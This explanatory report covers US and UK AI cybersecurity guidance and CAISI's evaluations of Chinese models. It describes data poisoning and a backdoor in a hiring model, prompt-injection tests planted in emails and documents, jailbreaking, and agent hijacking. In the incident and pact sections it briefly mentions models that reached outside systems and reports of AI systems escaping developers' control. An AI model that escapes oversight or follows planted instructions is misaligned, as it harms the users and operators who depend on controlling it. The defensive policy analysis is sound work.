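SP 800-218A is for organisations that make generative models, build them into products or buy them. NIST adapted it from its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of good practices for all software makers. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST divides each practice into tasks and gives each task a priority and recommendations specific to AI.

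One of these tasks is for the developer to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before using it to train, test or adjust a model. Manual checks can easily miss poisoning. If an attacker has planted 250 documents in a collection of 10 million, and the developer's staff read 1,000 chosen at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of coming across even one planted document, and they would still have to recognise it. The developer therefore also needs automated searches and reliable sources of data.

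In the hiring example, a search for false records would find nothing because all the records are true, but a search for phrases that predict success suspiciously well might find the backdoor. SP 800-218A covers generative AI and dual-use foundation models, so it doesn't formally apply to the company's predictive model, though its advice would be just as useful there.

### Control overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", ranging from access rules to emergency power. A companion document, SP 800-53B, provides three sets of security controls, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for most of their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily.

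An overlay adapts controls to a particular technology or situation. It can add or remove controls, change their wording, fill in blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation, or explain how a control applies. In August 2025, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposed a series of overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development.

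NIST (2026) showed what an overlay might look like in an outline for predictive AI, written for a workshop on 14 January. One of its examples adapts control AC-06, "least privilege". In the general catalogue, this control limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access they need for their tasks. The overlay keeps that requirement and explains it for AI:

- The limits apply to models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as people.
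- Organisations should consider giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own identity, which no other program shares.
- A program's account should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources.
- The control applies throughout the system's life, and the access that people and programs need will change during that time.

NIST links the control to two attacks in the taxonomy: data poisoning, and model poisoning, where the attacker alters the model. The hiring company could let its retraining program read the hiring records but not edit them, and let recruiters add records but not change the model. This would make sabotage by an employee harder, but wouldn't stop the dishonest agency.

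The catalogue's control on vulnerability scanning, RA-05, for example, lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The overlay's adapted version recommends scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Without this guidance, a company that scans its office computers every month might retrain a model three times between scans.

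NIST builds an overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. The outline covers 11 controls, of which five are already in the moderate baseline and six would be added to it. It does not change the wording of any underlying requirement, so most of the new material is explanation.

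Some of the outline's matches between controls and attacks need more work. It links a control against denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, to model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model by sending it questions. Energy-latency attacks, which the taxonomy classes as attacks on availability, are a closer match. NIST described the contents as illustrative and asked for comments, so the matches may well change.

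The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June. The project's page lists nothing newer than the January outline, although NIST updated it on 20 October 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" in the name. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It plans to cover agents last, although the new draft taxonomy focuses on them.

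### The Cyber AI Profile

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) helps an organisation decide what to work on first. It is broader than an overlay, which tells specialists how to apply individual controls. The profile is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, and was written by staff at NIST and MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

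The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A "profile" adapts these outcomes to a particular group's needs. The AI profile applies them to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The third area matters even to a company with no AI of its own, since its staff can receive convincing fake emails written by a language model.

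One outcome is an up-to-date inventory of the organisation's software, services and systems. For AI, the inventory needs to include models and agents, along with the data and permissions they use. If the personnel department has bought a CV-screening service without telling the security team, for example, nobody will apply the least-privilege control to it.

SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, quoted Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni, who called the draft "great guidance" for people without much expertise in AI security but said it lacked guidance for complex systems in which one AI directs another. She argued that AI sets some of the parameters in such systems, so people can't control them as predictably as parts of the draft assume. Both comments are plausible, because a broad framework can help a beginner make an inventory of AI systems and still be too general for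 engineers who connect multiple agents.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to address some of these problems. The initiative supports industry-led standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research into agents' security and identity. It is a programme for developing standards, so it does not itself give companies a standard to comply with.

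CAISI had already asked the public in January which security threats are particular to agents, how well existing cybersecurity practices deal with them, and how to measure an agent's security. Replies were due by 9 March. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents could make the federal government more productive and better coordinated, but that deploying them without considering the dangers would be risky.

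In a separate paper from February, NIST asked how an organisation should identify its agents, decide what they may do and trace their actions to the people responsible. Companies have long managed accounts for employees and programs, but an agent has features of both. It has no legal responsibility and can run in many copies, like a program, but it chooses how to carry out a task, like an employee, so its owner can't list in advance every file it will need.

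If an employee lets an AI agent use her password to organise her travel, the agent can do everything she can, including reading the payroll. If a file disappears, the log shows only her name. An agent with its own identity could be given access to only her calendar and the booking system, and the log would show whether she or the agent acted.

Controlling access gets harder when agents delegate work. If the travel agent asks a second agent to compare hotels, the second should presumably have no more access than the first, and perhaps much less. The booking system also needs a way to check that the employee authorised the whole chain. If the two agents come from different companies, both companies need to use the same method, so this is one of the few areas of AI security where a shared technical standard is necessary.

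Better ways of identifying agents wouldn't prevent every hijacking, because an agent hijacked by a malicious email is still using its own account and acting within its permissions. Narrow permissions would limit what the attacker could make it do.

### Handling incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and public bodies defend themselves against cyberattacks. In 2024 it held two exercises with industry, the second focused on financial services, in which participants talked through an imaginary security incident involving AI. CISA used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and how CISA will use it.

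*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, uses the playbook's definition of an incident. It covers events that threaten, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. Poisoning a hiring model would count, but a chatbot encouraging a user to harm himself would not if nobody had tampered with it.

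Raunak and Cihon therefore proposed separating AI cybersecurity incidents, in which somebody attacks the AI system, from AI-induced incidents, in which the system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. Their examples of AI-induced incidents include a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon, and a failure in critical infrastructure. They planned separate work on each category, which makes sense because different people may have to respond. For example, a security team can restore clean training data but may know nothing about pathogens or mental health.

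An event can belong to both categories. If an attacker hijacks a company's agent and uses it to steal from a supplier, the agent is the target of one incident and the cause of another. The company needs to find out how the attacker took control of the agent, and the supplier needs to find out what the agent took, but neither can easily do so alone.

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) raised a related problem with NIST's guide to incident response. The guide dates from 2004, and NIST finished its third revision in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). Nelson pointed out that AI can be the target of an attack, a tool for deceiving people, or a way for an attacker or defender to do more. Only the first fits the playbook's definition. When attackers use AI against an organisation that has none, it is unclear what new advice its incident team needs, since a faster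 attack may only require a faster version of the usual response.

Companies also need to know whom to tell. In FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Who communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
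| Information sharing | Learning from each other and preventing harm | Continuous | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions |
| Incident reporting | Keeping the authorities informed | Within a set period after an incident | Usually a company to an authority |
| Incident response | Dealing with the harm and recovering | As soon as somebody identifies the incident | The organisation's own teams and those affected |

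CISA's playbook mainly concerns information sharing. The forum warned governments against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, and against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Its members would benefit from lighter reporting rules, but the first warning is reasonable because a company that could face an investigation for mentioning a suspected weakness has a good reason to keep quiet. The second is weaker, since an authority could ask for a short notice immediately and a full analysis later.

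In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents, after models under test had reached outside systems (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

On 2 November NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Future work includes updating the incident response guide, helping model developers prepare for incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities is particularly important for agents, because when one causes harm, the developer may know the model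 best, the deployer may hold the records, and the user may be the only person who knows what the agent was supposed to do.

### Use of the guidelines and the burden on smaller firms

Other guidelines provide the clearest evidence that anyone uses these documents. NIST uses the attack taxonomy to select controls for its overlays. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, also lists the taxonomy, but this shows only that officials know about it. It is much harder to find out how many companies have changed their practices because of the guidelines, or whether those that did suffered fewer successful attacks.

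Government purchasing could increase the use of NIST's AI guidance. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance, including the Cyber AI Profile, because the Pentagon has often required suppliers to follow NIST's cybersecurity standards (*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*).

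That prospect makes the number of documents a bigger problem. A small company that adapts a language model, uses it in an agent and sells the agent to the government might have to consult the taxonomy, SP 800-218A, two or three overlays, the Cyber AI Profile and the incident guide. It may have only one security employee to do this, whereas a large company can assign a team. The outline of the predictive AI overlay, which covers just one of the five planned uses, proposes 48 controls beyond the 11 it works through.

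Organisations other than NIST also publish security frameworks that apply to AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, matches 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks in its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). The crosswalk's existence suggests that companies have trouble keeping track of so many frameworks. It helps by letting a company that has implemented a control under one framework look up the equivalents in the others.

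NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them from the overlays and from its advice on AI risk. The overlays build on controls that many organisations already have. NIST has proposed linking the overlays to SP 800-218A and its draft guidance on misuse risk, so that developers could use one set of controls for all three.

This is a good answer for a company that can choose which suggestions to follow. It helps less if a customer demands the whole list, or if the company lacks the expertise to tell which suggestions apply. The overlays also assume that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which may be more work for a small firm than the AI controls. NIST has asked for alternatives to that assumption and says it intends to revisit it.

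## US government tests of frontier models and the use of NIST guidelines in procurement and law

NIST's AI center tests advanced models and advises others on how to test them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It has published only a few of the results, and most of those concern Chinese models.

### The voluntary testing agreements

The center announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May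 2026.

NIST (2026) told an advisory committee in March what its agreements with developers provide:

- access to models before and after release;
- confidential sharing of results, which helps the developer improve its safeguards and the center improve its tests;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that the center's staff can "jailbreak" a model (get around its restrictions) and look for security flaws.

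The waiver is necessary because companies' terms of service usually forbid the attacks a red team needs to carry out. Developers also frequently give the center versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can detect abilities that refusals might otherwise hide, such as writing an attack program.

Developers keep control over what happens after a test. NIST describes any improvements to their products as voluntary, and its announcement mentions no passing score, power to delay a release, or minimum testing period. The time available limits what the center can find out. An automated benchmark might take a few days, but an uplift study with several hundred volunteers could take months, so a developer that hands over a model a week before launch effectively rules out such a study.

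Confidentiality makes developers more willing to share an unreleased model, since competitors won't read about its weaknesses. It also gives them time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. But customers and outside researchers don't know what the center found, or whether the developer acted on it, unless someone chooses to tell them.

The center has separate research agreements with organisations such as METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. These agreements give it access to company data on how AI is spreading and to private benchmarks, whose answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

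### Testers from other agencies

The center is too small to employ specialists in every danger it tests for, so in November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it still chairs, to borrow them from other agencies. MeriTalk reported that the first members came from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They work on test methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

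Some of the knowledge needed to evaluate models is secret. If a model explains how to build part of a nuclear weapon, perhaps only someone with access to classified information can judge whether the explanation is right. The center's mandate gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, but the May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the center would test the three companies' models in such environments.

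The taskforce can pass classified findings to the agencies that need them, but those findings are of little use to a standards committee because its members can't examine the evidence. Somebody would first have to declassify the tests or design unclassified versions.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The center doesn't need a developer's consent to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks. The table shows seven of them and leaves out two maths tests with results similar to those of the maths test listed.

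| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Solve advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
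| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind abstract patterns | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve hard school maths problems | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) calculated the overall scores with the simple formula from NIST's work on statistics, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, which means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

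DeepSeek's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the center concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of about two months.

The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 33 to 39 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. On the other six tests, its lead was never more than 7 points. The center built PortBench itself and keeps it private, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used are also unpublished. The lead may have been smaller on the other tests because DeepSeek trained its model on material close to the public ones. The maths tests may also have become too easy to separate the models, since all four scored at least 90%. The scores alone can't show how much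 each explanation contributed.

The lag also depends on how the center weights the tests. It gives the five subjects equal weight, so one abstract reasoning test can count as much as three maths tests combined. A company choosing a model for routine software repairs would see almost no lag in the SWE-Bench results.

UK AISI used different tests and found a smaller gap. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. This five-month lag in one subject is consistent with the eight-month lag across five subjects, but quoting either figure without naming the tests would be misleading.

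The center also compared the cost of running DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both models had solved. It compared total costs rather than token prices because models can use different numbers of tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) to do the same work. DeepSeek charged more per token for new input and less for output. Its total cost was lower on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

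### GLM-5.2 and the difference between ability and safeguards

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured ability and cost. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also covered hijacking and resistance to misuse. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was closer to the frontier, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI found the same four-month gap on its own cyber tasks.

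The hardest cyber test was ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

The center tested GLM-5.2's resistance to known attacks by running it as an office agent and planting instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. The center tried 31 public attacks on one set of tasks, picked the best one for each situation, and then measured how often it worked on other tasks. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

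The center then used a program that writes attacks, tests them on the model and develops the most successful ones further. It found attacks that worked. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. NIST had told its advisory committee that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, and GLM-5.2's perfect score on the public attacks is a good example. The second test used only one harmful task and one way of planting the attack, so it's weak evidence for a general ranking.

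In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused 30 plainly malicious cyber requests most of the time, even when the center used a public jailbreak, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. Those tasks involved building attacks on a browser, which is dangerous but which security researchers do legitimately, and they contained no obvious sign of bad intent. Testing only the plainly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it is.

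GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The center scored whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, but not whether they were correct. A detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it might not help anyone make the pathogen.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they can add separate filters that screen requests and answers. In the safeguard tests, the American models had the filters used in their public versions, while GLM-5.2 had none, as it would if somebody downloaded it and ran it alone. The comparison realistically reflects what users encounter, but it doesn't show which company better trained its model to refuse harmful requests. A business running GLM-5.2 could add filters, and a criminal could also remove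 the trained refusals.

For the ability tests, however, the center switched off the American models' filters but left the trained refusals in place for every model. The scores may therefore still understate what an attacker could get from a model after removing its refusals.

### The joint American and British test of Kimi K3

The American and British institutes have tested models together since 2024, when they examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. They published their most recent joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, so the company could still have changed its plans when the report came out.

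Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and runs through about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the models got this far on average:

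| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| The most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. One success proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but its success rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker with seven tries would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

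The simulation was easier than a real attack in some important ways. Nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure the simulation could be completed. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended company systems if told to and given initial access. That conclusion is careful, but still worrying for small companies.

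### How closely the reports follow NIST's advice

In its draft on benchmarks, NIST asks evaluators to report enough detail for others to understand and repeat a test. The center does this fairly well. It names the software that ran the agents, gives most of the settings and explains how it combined the scores. Before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had set up the models correctly. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests; GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

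The center also explains its token budgets, which matter for comparing agents. It gave each model a million "weighted" tokens for a PortBench task. Output counts in full, each new piece of input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the agent rereads, counts at another 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens, read 600,000 new ones and processed 20 million in total would use 938,000 of its budget:

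400,000 + 0.23 × 600,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 938,000.

The DeepSeek report gives margins of error for the overall scores but not for individual benchmarks, while the GLM-5.2 report gives them for individual benchmarks. The center estimated DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking puzzles from a subset of the tasks, so one of the largest differences in the table depends partly on a statistical model. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench because it is private. Neither report describes checking whether agents cheated, although the center had published research on this problem.

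The GLM-5.2 report gives that model's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, but the joint report on Kimi K3, published six days later, gives GLM-5.2 24% without explanation. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but it suggests that the setup, the scoring or the model's settings changed, and readers can't find out which.

### Do the reports serve trade policy?

There are good reasons to ask whether a government center can judge foreign competitors fairly. According to NIST's March slides, the center's areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. In its AI Action Plan, the administration asks for research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed the rapid spread of Chinese models worldwide among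 its main points, which is as much a commercial concern as a technical one.

The choice of subjects raises the same question. The center evaluated another Chinese model in November 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, before the three 2026 assessments described above. These reports use American models mainly as a standard of comparison, which the Chinese models fail to meet.

In response to suspicions of cherry-picking, the center says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. Chris Fall, then its director, also called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI. Fixing the tests in advance does protect against cherry-picking, and it is more convincing than a promise of independence. But it doesn't show that the center chose the right tests, and it doesn't affect which models the center writes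 about.

The results are better evidence of fairness. The 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and ability, but in 2026 the center reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent. It also found GLM-5.2 unusually resistant to hijacking. UK AISI's tests found the same four-month lag in GLM-5.2's cyber ability. The measurements therefore look sound, at least where somebody else has checked them. Policy is more likely to have influenced the selection of models and the headlines.

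### Federal purchasing

Testing can affect the market more directly when the government is the customer. The center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to NIST, the agreement will support evaluating AI during procurement for USAi, the GSA platform that gives agencies access to AI models.

An agency buying a chatbot has different questions from the TRAINS taskforce, such as whether the model can summarise a benefits claim correctly, whether it leaks personal data and how much each answer costs. A model's score at attacking browsers won't help much with these. NIST's draft on benchmarks is more useful because it advises evaluators to start from what they want to find out. NIST presents the draft as part of its response to the AI Action Plan's request for guidelines that federal agencies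 can use to run their own evaluations.

The GSA agreement doesn't require suppliers to follow NIST's draft guidelines. If GSA wanted to require them in contracts, it would have to consider Circular A-119, which tells agencies to prefer consensus standards to ones the government has written alone. GSA might be able to justify requiring the draft, because there is no finished consensus standard for benchmarking language models to use instead. It could also avoid the problem by using the guidelines only for its own tests.

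### State laws

Some states have given companies legal reasons to follow recognised frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through red-teaming. Discovering it through an internal review is also a defence if the company substantially complied with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

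California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on the same day. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. The provision doesn't name a document that they have to follow. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, was closer to the Texas model. It offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and complied with a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

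These laws refer mainly to frameworks for managing risk. A company could qualify for the Texas defence without using NIST's drafts on benchmarks, misuse or uplift. It would need records of its reviews and decisions, which a court can examine more easily than a test's margin of error.

The AI Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. If NIST makes similar changes to the Generative AI Profile, the conditions of the Texas defence will change too, without a vote in the Texas legislature, because the law refers to the Profile's latest version. Naming a particular edition would avoid this, but could leave companies following outdated advice.

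### The reported halt in publication

In June 2026, the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which relied on another outlet's unnamed sources. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

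That description is too broad if taken literally. The center released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, according to NIST, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. It later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. It also helped produce the October advice on handling incidents with AI agents, and it released the draft on uplift studies on 24 November.

A narrower halt would fit these facts. All the model assessments the center is known to have published after June concern Chinese models, and the autumn documents are mostly guidance with no information about particular companies. The administration may have stopped only reports on American models, or it may have required approval for each report and allowed some through. Officials have confirmed neither explanation.

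For American models, the June order may have changed less than the news coverage suggests. The center's list of news and updates includes no separate capability report on an American model since the joint tests of 2024. Any later test results for American models have reached the public mostly as comparison figures in reports about Chinese models. If the center found a serious weakness in an unreleased American model, it may well have told the developer and other agencies, but the public would have no way of knowing.

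### Who controls the center

In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. With a budget of $10 million and no permanent director, the center is poorly placed to resist pressure from senior officials.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. In November,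 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so, but one protection against it has weakened. On 19 August, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, revised its scientific integrity policy to remove commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, according to a September letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but the policy covers the department's agencies generally.

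Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the government's voluntary testing framework works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office refused to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The administration had reached an agreement with the group in September.

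The case for moving the center closer to the White House is that test results are of little use if nobody powerful reads them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Supporters also think the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. This is reasonable, because the president's advisers can call a company's chief executive about a dangerous result, while the acting head of a small NIST office may struggle to get a reply. The advisers can also ask Congress for a larger budget for the center, which OpenAI has publicly supported.

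But the White House could have those benefits without controlling what the center publishes. The center could brief the president's staff immediately and still release its methods and unclassified results on a fixed schedule, with career scientists deciding the wording. An official who wanted to delay a report would then have to do so openly.

### The voluntary safety pact of September 2026

In September, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake what he called "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that he also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups. He also asked his science advisers to study AI risks.

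Under President Biden, the leading developers had already agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the government and follow its guidelines on testing. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept to the new pact. The center could do some of the monitoring, since it already has agreements with five of the largest developers and experience testing their models. It would need more staff, and the companies would have to let it publish at least whether they had kept their promises.

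## The UK code of practice that became a European cybersecurity standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025 and submitted the text to ETSI, a standards body, which adopted it as a European Standard ten months later. The standard is also voluntary. NIST, by contrast, issues its cybersecurity guidelines for AI in its own name.

| Date | Document | Status |
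|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Draft code with 12 principles | Consultation closed on 9 August 2024 |
| 31 January 2025 | UK code of practice with 13 principles | Voluntary; the government plans to update it to match the standard |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification, the first ETSI version of the code |
| May 2025 | ETSI TR 104 128 | Implementation guide; advice only |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, adopted on 8 December |
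| No date | ETSI TS 104 216 | Guidance on assessing conformity; still in development in January 2026 |

### The consultation

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the draft code, starting from guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with CISA and other countries' agencies. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government asked for comments on both the draft and the plan to take it to ETSI. The consultation covered attacks on AI systems but not attacks that use AI.

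The department had some evidence that companies needed advice. For the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, IFF Research asked businesses in key sectors how they used and protected AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, 47% of the organisations that used AI had no security practices specific to it. Some may still have been reasonably safe, since ordinary access controls also protect AI systems.

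The consultation drew 123 responses. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question supported the plan. Fewer respondents, 45%, thought the draft gave enough detail, while 32% thought it didn't and the rest didn't know. The government incorrectly called the 45% "a majority", but it also commissioned the technology company Kainos to write a guide with practical examples.

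The government made several changes before publishing the final code:

- It added a 13th principle, on disposing of data and models.
- It replaced the term "data controller", which has a specific meaning in data protection law, with "data custodian".
- It required developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which let other people check that a model file is genuine. The draft had only recommended this.
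- It cut back the provisions on testing.

Some respondents had found the testing provisions too prescriptive because there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. The ETSI standard is vaguer about testing as a result. If ISO and IEC finish their planned specification on red-teaming, ETSI could refer to it in a later edition.

The government also announced that it had made continuous monitoring of infrastructure a requirement, but the published code and the European Standard only recommend it.

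### Roles and principles

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives most of its duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators put it to use in an organisation. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity.

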